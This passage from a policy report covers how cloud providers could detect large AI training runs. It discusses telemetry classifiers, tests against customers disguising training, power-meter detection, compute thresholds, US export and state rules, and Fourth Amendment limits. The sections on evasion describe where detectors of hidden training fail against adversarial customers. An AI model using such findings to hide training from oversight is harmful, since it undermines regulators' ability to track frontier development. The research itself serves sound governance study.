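5. It compares the customer's answer with the classifier's result and investigates further if the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

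The list in the first step could be short, because providers tend to specialise in a few configurations. Most customers never rent anything on the list, so they would not face further checks.

A declaration gives the provider a specific claim to test. Suppose Tarn declares that it is training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The declared run therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 operations per token, or 9 × 10^24 for all 15 trillion tokens.

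That would be 29% of what Tarn's chips could perform in 90 days, which is a plausible utilisation. But if the provider measured 45%, Tarn would have used about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, or 5 × 10^24 more than it had declared. The extra could come from failed runs, smaller experiments or a larger model than Tarn had declared. The provider couldn't tell which from the total, but it could ask Tarn to account for the difference.

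In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) applies the same idea to whole companies. He proposes that frontier AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that nearly any restriction on AI research would need these verified reports, because a company could otherwise break the rules on chips that nobody was monitoring effectively. The auditors, rather than the cloud provider, would judge how the computing power was used, and the provider's usage records could help them.

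Heim and colleagues based their optimism about classifiers on academic results. Researchers had collected readings from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT, and classifiers trained on this data were 95% accurate at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues warned that classification would be harder in real clouds, because the researchers behind such results had mostly run the jobs themselves, with standardised software and on few types of hardware. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm could lead to a report to a regulator.

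### Tests on disguised training

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) listed workload classification among the field's unsolved problems. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated it as ready for use with cooperative customers but noted that nobody had systematically tested it against customers trying to evade it, which two studies have since done.

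*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) reports 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

| Kind of job | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, and language models with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of evasion strategy |
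| Inference | 352 | Chatbots, speech recognition and image generation |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips |

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine basic readings from NVIDIA's management software once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving to and from the chip. None of these includes the customer's code, data or model weights, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the job. An earlier tool reads more detailed counters, and Rahman and Tajdari calculate that it would make a job take at least 13 times as long.

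A provider cannot identify training from a single measurement. Rahman and Tajdari first considered a simple test based on how many calculations a chip performs for each byte of data it moves. They tried 286 configurations of jobs that were not training, and 101 fell within the range typical of training, so a provider using that test alone would have flagged more than a third of them.

They therefore looked at how the readings changed over time. They divided each run into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell in a regular rhythm. They then classified the windows with a random forest, a set of decision trees (here 400) that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the statistics and vote on the answer.

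The classifier was 98.2% accurate at distinguishing training from everything else. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from a run together, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had trained on. It also worked on unfamiliar hardware, which is encouraging for providers because they regularly install new chips. Each time they left one GPU model out of the training data and tested the classifier on ordinary jobs on that GPU, it was more than 99% accurate.

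Disguised training was harder to recognise. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to hide training and then retrained the classifier on them. The first version, trained only on ordinary jobs, missed some strategies completely. Once trained on examples of a strategy, the classifier detected every later use of that strategy in their tests.

A real evader might invent a new strategy, so the researchers also withheld one family of strategies at a time from the training data. Detection then averaged 95.2% for evaders who had no inside knowledge of the classifier. In the last round, the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier and design jobs to exploit its weaknesses. An improved classifier that had not been trained on the particular strategy was only 43–87% accurate against these jobs.

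The lower figure came from fine-tuning that changes only a small part of an existing model, and the higher one from fine-tuning that updates the whole model. Neither closely resembles training a frontier model from scratch. The constant exchange of data between GPUs is difficult to hide, and on machines where several GPUs worked together, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, even when it had not seen the method of disguise before.

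A classifier becomes less reliable when a job differs from the examples it was trained on, especially if the customer knows how the classifier works. A provider would therefore have a reason to keep the details secret, but that would make it hard for a customer whose job was wrongly flagged to challenge the result.

The study also used at most eight GPUs in a single machine, whereas a frontier run uses thousands of machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain distinctive because they need so much communication, but did not test this. They also left out other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and services that answer many users at once, which take up much of the capacity in an AI data centre.

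### Whether the provider can trust the readings

All of these results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. A cloud provider that controls the hypervisor can be fairly confident of this. On bare metal, the customer could falsify the readings, so the provider would have to rely on outside measurements such as power and network traffic.

Outside measurements can also expose evasion that the GPU's own readings miss. Rahman and Tajdari connected one desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the plug's power readings with the GPU's. With ordinary AI and scientific jobs, the computer drew 68–80 watts more than the GPU reported. With some disguised jobs, the difference was 180–230 watts because the disguise kept the main processor busy.

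In October, Kimpson and colleagues tested how well they could detect training from a facility's power readings alone. Chips that train a model together repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method tracks this rhythm even as its speed drifts, but it needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second.

Only one of eight simulated strategies for hiding the rhythm worked. In its strongest form, it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training experiments, the strategy also required 93–267% more computing power to train a model equally well. A customer using it would have to rent far more chip-hours, making its bill more conspicuous.

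Kimpson and colleagues' results come from simulated data centres, so they need confirming in real ones. But they suggest that a provider could check bare-metal customers without access to their machines, at least where it can meter one customer's chips separately from everyone else's.

This assumes that the provider and the developer are different companies. Google trains its own models in its own data centres, so it would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues want rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, but an outsider would then need readings that the operator couldn't alter. Rahman and Tajdari say this would require tamper-resistant hardware, signed data and protected monitoring software. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a 2026 overview by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools for verifying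 a treaty are not yet ready to deploy.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that a 2025 game-theoretic study of compute governance by RAND, a US research organisation, identified another possible signal in the mix of instructions a chip carries out. AI relies heavily on multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, so their share of all instructions helps to distinguish AI from other work. A provider would need detailed counters to measure that share.

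### Why most alarms could be false

Because frontier training runs are rare, a detector with 98.2% accuracy can still raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 large jobs and 50 of them are training runs above the legal threshold. If its detector correctly identifies 98.2% of those 50 and correctly clears 98.2% of the other 9,950, it raises 49 true alarms and 179 false ones, so only about one alarm in five is correct.

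These rates are assumptions. Rahman and Tajdari measured how well a classifier separates training from other work, but a provider would also have to separate frontier training from ordinary training. They also scored short windows, whereas a provider would have to judge a whole job. Nobody has published comparable error rates for identifying frontier training at the level of whole jobs.

The provider can do much better if it begins with the bill. A customer whose chips could not have performed 10^26 operations did not train a model of that size on them, whatever a classifier concludes. Suppose this rules out all but 400 of the 10,000 jobs:

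| What the provider checks | Assumed rates | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 jobs | 98.2% caught, 1.8% wrongly flagged | 49 | 179 |
| All 10,000 jobs | Rahman and Tajdari's own rates: 98.9% caught, 3.06% wrongly flagged | 49 | 304 |
| The 400 jobs with enough computing power | 98.2% caught, 1.8% wrongly flagged | 49 | 6 |

In this example, screening customers by the size of their bill removes far more false alarms than any likely improvement to the classifier. It also protects small customers, because the provider would never need to classify their work.

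Watching a job for longer should also help. A 90-day job contains about 259,000 windows of 30 seconds, so a few random mistakes would not matter. But a legitimate job that looks like training in one window may well look like training in all of them, so a provider could still be wrong about it after months of watching.

The provider must also decide how suspicious a job has to be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so its users can choose the threshold. They suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would accept more false alarms to avoid missing a run, while a provider would prefer not to flag legitimate customers. Amazon's search of its training data shows the risk of setting a loose threshold and reporting the results without checking them. A provider with a few dozen alarms a year could ask each flagged customer for an explanation before reporting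 anything.

### What a threshold misses

A provider that looked only for training runs above 10^26 operations would miss some of the most capable models, even if it counted operations perfectly. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

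In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification on X that the figure covers all of training, including the later stages. backslashN calls this very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. A reply points out that Kaplan wrote only about "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may well exceed 10^26. The old threshold might therefore still catch the biggest runs, but frontier training now starts below it.

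Thresholds also become less effective over time because developers find more efficient training methods. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability on the most demanding benchmarks falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. After two years, Tarn could train such a model in 90 days with its 4,000 chips at 40% utilisation.

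Lawmakers could lower the threshold as methods improve, but each reduction would cover more ordinary training and scientific computing and cause more false alarms. A cluster of 2,900 of the chips in the first example could reach 10^25 operations in 100 days, and many more customers rent clusters of that size.

Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run by letting it do more computation each time it answers a question. *Beyond Training* describes this as a way around training thresholds, and a provider would see it only as inference. Switching to an inference threshold would not solve the problem for long, because more efficient methods would make that threshold less effective too.

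Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to the results. Much of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. A classifier could therefore label a large part of this training as inference even if the developer was not hiding anything. Rahman and Tajdari's categories of ordinary training do not include reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how well a classifier would classify it.

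AI companies are considering metrics other than the number of computing operations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A cloud provider also could not measure loss from usage records. It would need to run the customer's model on a set of texts, and the model is customer content.

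A provider could instead start by checking who the customer is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites RAND's study for the point that identity checks do not depend on a compute threshold. Few companies train frontier models, so a provider could ask each of them for declarations whatever the size of the run. But it would not know to ask a newcomer like Tarn until someone found out what Tarn was building.

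## What have lawmakers asked providers to do about AI training?

US lawmakers and officials have mostly asked cloud providers to identify their large customers. Banks have followed similar "know your customer" rules for decades to prevent money laundering. Some proposals would also have required providers to report large training runs, but only those they already knew about.

### Reports on foreign customers

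The first of these measures, Executive Order 13984, was meant to stop foreign hackers from anonymously renting American servers to launch attacks, and had nothing to do with AI. The order, which President Trump signed in January 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers.

Egan and Heim applied the idea to AI in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They suggested that the government set a threshold of computing power, and that providers keep records on customers whose use exceeds it and report the high-risk ones.

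On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It required companies to tell the government about their largest models and any very large computing clusters they owned. It also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

Until Commerce chose its own definition, this meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, such a cluster needs at least 100,000 chips. Tarn Labs, the imaginary developer, has 4,000 chips, so its cluster would have been far below the threshold.

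Commerce published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024, combining Biden's training reports with the identity checks from Trump's earlier order. Providers would have had to collect and verify foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and contact information, and make sure that foreign companies reselling their services did the same. A provider that learned of a covered training run would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have included:

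- who the customer was and how it paid
- the estimated number of operations in the run
- the expected start and end dates
- the main type of AI chip
- the customer's cybersecurity practices, including how it protected the model's weights

A provider could take the customer's identity and the type of chip from its own records. It would have to ask the customer about security, and probably about the size of the run.

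Like the US duty to report CSAM, the proposal covered only what a provider already knew, so a provider that rented out thousands of chips without asking what they were for might have had nothing to report. But a provider would find it harder to stay completely unaware of a training run than of a photograph, because a customer that wants 100,000 connected chips has to negotiate with the provider for them.

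Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That removed the basis for the training reports but not for the identity checks, which are based on an order Trump himself issued in 2021 and left in place. Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule on either, so it seems no provider ever had to file a training report.

### California's cluster provisions

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered American customers too. Most of it concerned developers of very expensive AI models, but one part would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

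The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which generally meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. The operator would have had to:

1. identify the customer and record its business purpose and means of payment
2. assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
3. check this information again if the customer kept using that much computing power
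4. log the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, and when
5. keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to California's Attorney General on request
6. be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models

The bill based these duties on what the customer could do with its chips, which an operator can work out from the order. Assessing the customer's intention is harder, but an operator could ask questions and check whether the answers made sense. Neither task would have required the operator to read the customer's code or classify its workload. The shutdown requirement went further than the identity checks because it would have let the operator stop a run as well as learn about it.

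Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This was an objection to the bill's threshold rather than to the burden on cloud providers. But SB 53, the narrower frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, put its duties on developers and left out SB 1047's provisions on computing clusters.

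The EU's AI Act similarly requires the developer to notify the European Commission when a model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations. Cloud providers have no such duty, although their bills could help the Commission check a developer's figures.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), this was because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, had concluded in 2009 that its rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. BIS confirmed that view in 2014.

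ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, rented chips in this way at a data centre in Norway run by the British company Nscale, according to Morales (2026) in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. The customer in Nscale's accounts was Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, which supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

A new rule now restricts such arrangements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, meaning that it applies while the public can still comment on it. In the accompanying press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau described the aim as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super Intelligence"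 is the US government's new official term for AI.)

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Officials review applications case by case.

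The threshold for a significant volume is 12,000,000 units of "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. NVIDIA's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Because the calculation multiplies by the number of bits, the H100's extra speed on 8-bit numbers cancels out, and the result hardly depends on precision. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s. ByteDance's chips in Norway would be about six times the threshold, and Tarn's 4,000 chips would be about five times it if Tarn had a Chinese parent.

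This threshold is much lower than those in Biden's order and SB 1047. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers many customers that could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The threshold is also based on a customer's computing speed rather than its total computation, so the provider does not have to estimate the size of any training run.

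The provider also doesn't have to distinguish training from inference. The bureau wants to keep these companies from training or running advanced models, so it set one limit for both. A provider can usually tell from the order whether a customer is over that limit.

Whose chips count is less clear. TechPowerUp describes the total as every accelerator in the facility. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), applies the threshold to the computing power that restricted customers can use. The two totals could differ enormously for a data centre with 50,000 chips and one small Chinese customer. The firm recommends that operators consider separating restricted customers' computing from everyone else's, and that the industry raise the counting method in its comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

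The rule adds up "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system, so customers cannot avoid the threshold by spreading their work across them. It also covers indirect access, for example when a cloud reseller trains a model for a Chinese company. But a customer could still rent 500 H100s from each of several unrelated providers, and no provider would see the total.

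The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts serving restricted customers above the threshold, its owner or operator may need a licence even though the original shipment did not. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every year or two.

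The licence requirement applies when someone exports or re-exports chips, or transfers them within a foreign country. It therefore appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, even if a Chinese company rents them over the internet. The 2024 proposal would have applied to those customers, because it covered foreign clients of US providers.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to restricted buyers. Shipments to companies based in the United States are exempt on condition of regular reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. This condition does not require anyone to report customers' training runs.

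### Identity checks under the rule

The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including their direct and indirect ownership. The Norwegian case shows why checking a customer's name is not enough. Nscale's filings for a US stock-market listing did not mention ByteDance directly. A supporting document identified only Spring, a Singaporean company, as a significant customer, so a supplier relying on those documents would have seen only the Singaporean company.

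US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. This standard is stricter for providers than the "actual knowledge" that triggers CSAM reporting. A provider that suspected Spring had a Chinese parent could not protect itself by declining to ask.

Under the bureau's general guidance, an exporter can accept what its customer tells it unless something looks suspicious or a regulation specifically requires more. An exporter that sees warning signs, which the guidance calls "red flags", must ask further questions. A company that ordered 4,000 chips but had no website, no staff and a recently opened bank account would probably raise several red flags.

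### The exclusion for recommender systems

The rule makes one exception based on what the chips do. It requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. The bureau considers them less of a threat to national security. According to TechPowerUp, systems that generate text, images, video or code do not qualify for the exception.

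To use this exception, a data centre needs to know something about how its customer uses the chips. ByteDance is a difficult case because it uses AI to recommend videos on TikTok and also develops models that generate text and video. If it used its 2,000 chips in Norway only to recommend videos, the provider would presumably not need a licence for them. If ByteDance moved 400 of them to a video generator, those 400 alone would exceed the threshold, even though the customer, bill and building would be the same.

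The provider could start by asking the customer for a written declaration. The customer would describe its system, promise not to use the chips for anything else, and agree to tell the provider before making a change. A declaration takes little effort and keeps customer content private, but a customer that wanted to train a forbidden model could lie. The declaration could also become out of date, so the provider would have to ask for a new one from time to time.

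Providers could catch some false declarations by checking public information. A customer that claims to run a product recommendation system should sell products or have clients that do. If it advertises for engineers to train language models, or releases a new language model soon after renting the chips, the provider has a reason to ask questions. This check works better for well-known companies than for a new subsidiary with a single purpose.

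Usage records could provide more evidence, but they are poorly suited to this distinction. A classifier that correctly recognised training, like Rahman and Tajdari's, would not show whether the exception applied, because developers train recommender systems too. Many recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables of users and products, which might produce recognisable readings. Some newer ones use the same basic design as language models, so their readings may be much harder to distinguish from those of language models.

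Reading the customer's code would usually give a clearer answer. The provider could itself examine the code and training data, or have an independent auditor do so under a confidentiality agreement. Customers would accept an auditor more easily, because a large cloud provider may compete with them in AI. But an examination would not show what the customer ran afterward, and confidential computing could prevent the provider from checking for itself.

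In explaining the rule, the bureau describes due diligence on customers and their owners. It sets out no procedure for establishing the exception and does not tell data centres to inspect workloads. Under the general guidance, a declaration may be enough if nothing contradicts it and there are no warning signs. A provider that ignored a warning sign could be treated as knowing the truth.

Cautious providers may demand audits or detailed usage records that the rule does not require, because a data centre could lose access to new chips if it wrongly accepts a declaration but loses only a customer if it wrongly rejects one. Providers could also avoid this risk by applying for a licence anyway or by keeping restricted customers below the threshold.

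### Two bills in Congress

As drafted, the Cloud Security Act (H.R. 9546), introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026, would let providers disclose customer records and a limited amount of customer content to the Commerce Department. The bill's sponsors say current law generally forbids such disclosure.

The sponsors have an interest in showing that their bill is necessary, but their reading is consistent with the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers can voluntarily disclose to a government. None of the Act's exceptions was written for a paying customer that trains a large model.

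If the sponsors are right, providers' existing abuse scans don't give them permission to report AI training to Commerce. Google sends its mining alerts to the customer, and CSAM reports have their own exception. Neither justification would cover a report to Commerce on Tarn's chip-hours.

The 2024 proposal would have had the same problem, because a regulation cannot override a statute. Commerce could have required reports only where the Stored Communications Act already allowed them, for example with the customer's consent.

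The disclosure language would protect a provider that chose to tell Commerce about a suspicious customer, but it would not require providers to report such customers, help find them, or give providers access to encrypted memory. The language's inclusion of content matters because chip-hours and power readings reveal little about how a customer built its model, whereas even a small part of the customer's code could reveal trade secrets.

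The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department restrict foreign access to controlled chips and other controlled technology over a network, including through a cloud service. It would do this by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind US export controls. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval.

Commerce went ahead with its November rule without this new power, by requiring licences for the chips that data centres receive. The bill would let it regulate chip rental directly. That could cover chips inside the United States, and it would strengthen Commerce's response to anyone who argued that its 2009 and 2014 opinions had put cloud computing outside the export rules. The bill would not by itself make providers examine customers' work, but Commerce would have to decide in later regulations how providers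 should recognise forbidden access.

### Identity, reporting or searching

None of these measures expressly requires providers to search for training runs. The remote-access rule is the only one in force that requires providers to check their customers. Its exception for recommender systems comes closest to requiring them to find out what a customer is running.

| Measure | Status | What it asks of providers |
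|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Not revoked with Biden's order; apparently no final rule | **Identity checks** on foreign customers |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) and the proposed rule of 2024 | Order revoked in January 2025; apparently no final rule | **Identity checks**, and **reporting what is known** about foreign customers' large training runs |
| SB 1047's cluster provisions | Vetoed in September 2024 | **Identity checks** and questions about purpose, with records for the Attorney General on request |
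| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | **Identity checks**, including on ultimate owners; no express duty to search, but one exception depends on the customer's work |
| Cloud Security Act | Bill introduced in June 2026 | **Reporting what is known**, as a permission to disclose it to Commerce |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House in January 2026 | Nothing directly; Commerce could require **identity checks** or more in later rules |

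## Would a duty to look for training runs survive the US Constitution?

US law has never required providers to search for CSAM, so courts have not had to decide whether such a duty would be constitutional. A law ordering cloud providers to look for AI training runs would raise that question. Customers could object under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches, and providers could object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. A duty to count chip-hours and report them would probably survive both objections, but a duty to inspect customers' code or memory might not.

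### Why courts have accepted CSAM scanning

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company that searches its customers' files violates it only if the company acts as the government's agent. The search may still break a contract or a statute.

In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Google conducted a private search when its software matched two pictures in a Gmail account to known CSAM. According to Lu, that court treats a company as a government agent if the company performs a public function, if the government compels the search, or if the two cooperate closely enough. Google had to report the CSAM it found, but no statute required it to run the hash matching, so the government had not compelled the search.

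Other appeals courts put more weight on motive. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Washington State, asks whether the government knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Companies that scan for CSAM have easily shown that they had their own reasons. In one case, Facebook needed only a brief statement that it had "an independent business purpose" for monitoring its platform.

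The organisation that receives the reports can count as a government body or agent even when the provider does not. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the email provider AOL had matched one of four pictures attached to an email and forwarded the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC, although nominally private, was a government body or at least a government agent, partly because Congress had given it special duties and powers. NCMEC's search went further than AOL's because the analyst opened the email and the three other pictures.

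Congress could direct reports on Tarn Labs to a private auditor instead of the Commerce Department, but if it gave that auditor powers like NCMEC's, a court might treat the auditor as part of the government too.

### Files that no employee has opened

The police may repeat a private company's search without a warrant as long as they learn nothing significant beyond what the company found. The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which delivery workers opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called a federal drug agent. The Supreme Court let the agent reopen the package because there was "virtual certainty" that it held nothing else of significance.

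Appeals courts disagree about how this rule applies when software has matched a picture but no employee has opened the user's copy.

| Appeals court | Case | Do police need a warrant to open the file? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | No |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | Yes |
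| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | No |

In *United States v. Lowers*, Judge Thacker (2026) described a user who uploaded 156 files to Google Drive, all of which matched Google's list. A Google employee opened 31 of them. Months later, a detective opened at least three of the others without a warrant. Thacker held that this was an unlawful search, because a hash is a string of characters that does not describe the picture. Google's staff had earlier looked at matching pictures in other people's files, but Thacker reasoned that a search of a stranger's files cannot reduce a user's privacy in his own. The conviction still stood because the detective's search was too remote from the evidence used at trial.

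Judge Newsom (2026) reached the opposite result four months later in *United States v. Richard Brillhart*. Newsom argued that a computer calculates the hash from the file's contents, so a match shows that a human reviewer has already judged the same picture. The software only saves a second person from looking at it, and is less likely than a person to confuse two pictures.

The two courts had different evidence about Google's system. In *Brillhart*, witnesses testified that two files with the same hash are the same file, which describes an exact hash. In *Lowers*, a Google employee said the system finds "exact or very similar" pictures, which sounds more like a perceptual hash, and the government offered no evidence of its accuracy. Newsom cites an earlier court's finding of one error in 50 billion, the same figure given in the unexplained claim about PhotoDNA. EPIC's *United States v. Miller*,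 a case summary by a privacy organisation, notes that neither Google nor the government had produced the matching algorithm in that case either.

The Supreme Court could settle the disagreement. In June 2026, Wisconsin asked the Court not to hear a case about a matched Snapchat video, according to Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026). Wisconsin argued that the state court's ruling was not final and that the case was poorly suited to resolving the issue.

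An automated alarm about a training run would be a weaker basis for a warrantless search than a hash match, even in the courts that favour the police. No reviewer has examined an earlier copy of Tarn's run, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, with its 3% false-alarm rate, falls far short of virtual certainty. Newsom also left open whether a private search must involve a human at some stage. Officials would probably need a warrant to read Tarn's disks after a classifier flagged its job.

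An employee could check the alarm first by examining Tarn's files. Officials could then look at whatever the employee had seen, provided the search was truly private. Lu describes this as a fine line for providers, because the more they investigate to comply with a monitoring law, the harder it is to argue that they are acting for their own reasons. The problem is smaller if the provider reports only the usage records behind the alarm, since officials would see only what the provider's staff already had.

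### What a legal command would change

Lu thinks the 2024 proposed rule on foreign customers would not have made providers government agents, because it covered only training runs they already knew about. If Congress instead ordered providers to scan every large job, it would compel the search, whereas the Sixth Circuit found no such compulsion in *Miller*.

A provider could still say that it had its own reasons for looking. Lu notes that the large providers' acceptable use policies all forbid some malicious uses, and that a provider has an interest in enforcing its rules. This argument might work if the customer were building a tool for cyberattacks. It would be weak in Tarn's case, because none of those policies limits the size of a training run. A provider could add a limit, but if it did so just after Congress passed a monitoring law, a court would have good reason to doubt that the motive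 was commercial. Lu also argues that because providers are not publicly known to inspect the details of customers' models, it would be hard for them to present new inspections as ordinary business.

Congress might also turn private searches into government ones without requiring them. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to carry out some drug and alcohol tests and allowed others. It held that the Fourth Amendment applied even to the optional tests, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to them and made clear that it wanted the results. A law that only permitted providers to disclose records, like the Cloud Security Act, would be weaker encouragement. But if officials also pressed providers to scan, a customer could argue that the scans were not truly voluntary.

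Even then, the customer could still lose, because the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. In *Skinner*, the Court upheld the warrantless tests because their main purpose was to prevent train accidents, not to prosecute workers. The government could defend AI monitoring in the same way, but it would have to explain why constantly scanning every large customer was as reasonable as testing workers after an accident or a broken safety rule. A court would probably be more willing to accept a scan of power use than a scan of code.

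### Usage records after *Chatrie*

The difference between records and content goes back to two Supreme Court cases. In a 1976 bank-records case, also called *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that a customer had no Fourth Amendment claim to cheques and deposit slips held by his bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held the same for the phone numbers a person dials. Both customers had voluntarily given the information to a company, which might pass it on. Lawyers call this reasoning the third-party doctrine.

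Lu applies the third-party doctrine to cloud computing and concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect records of how much computing a customer bought and used. Providers collect these records for ordinary business reasons, as telephone companies do with the numbers their customers dial. Lu expects training data and other stored content to remain protected because they are more like the conversation than the number dialled.

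The Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone-location records from a mobile carrier. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended that protection to shorter periods and to a service that users choose to turn on. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime, and eventually received three names. Six of the nine justices agreed that this was a search, even though it covered only two hours of data on each user. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable.

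*Chatrie* has strengthened the case for protecting customer content since Lu wrote in 2025. The majority compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. Tarn could say the same of its code and model weights. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result for different reasons, would ask whether the data was the user's property. He noted that the user could edit, export and delete his location history and that many states treat computer data as property. Both points would apply at least as well to model weights.

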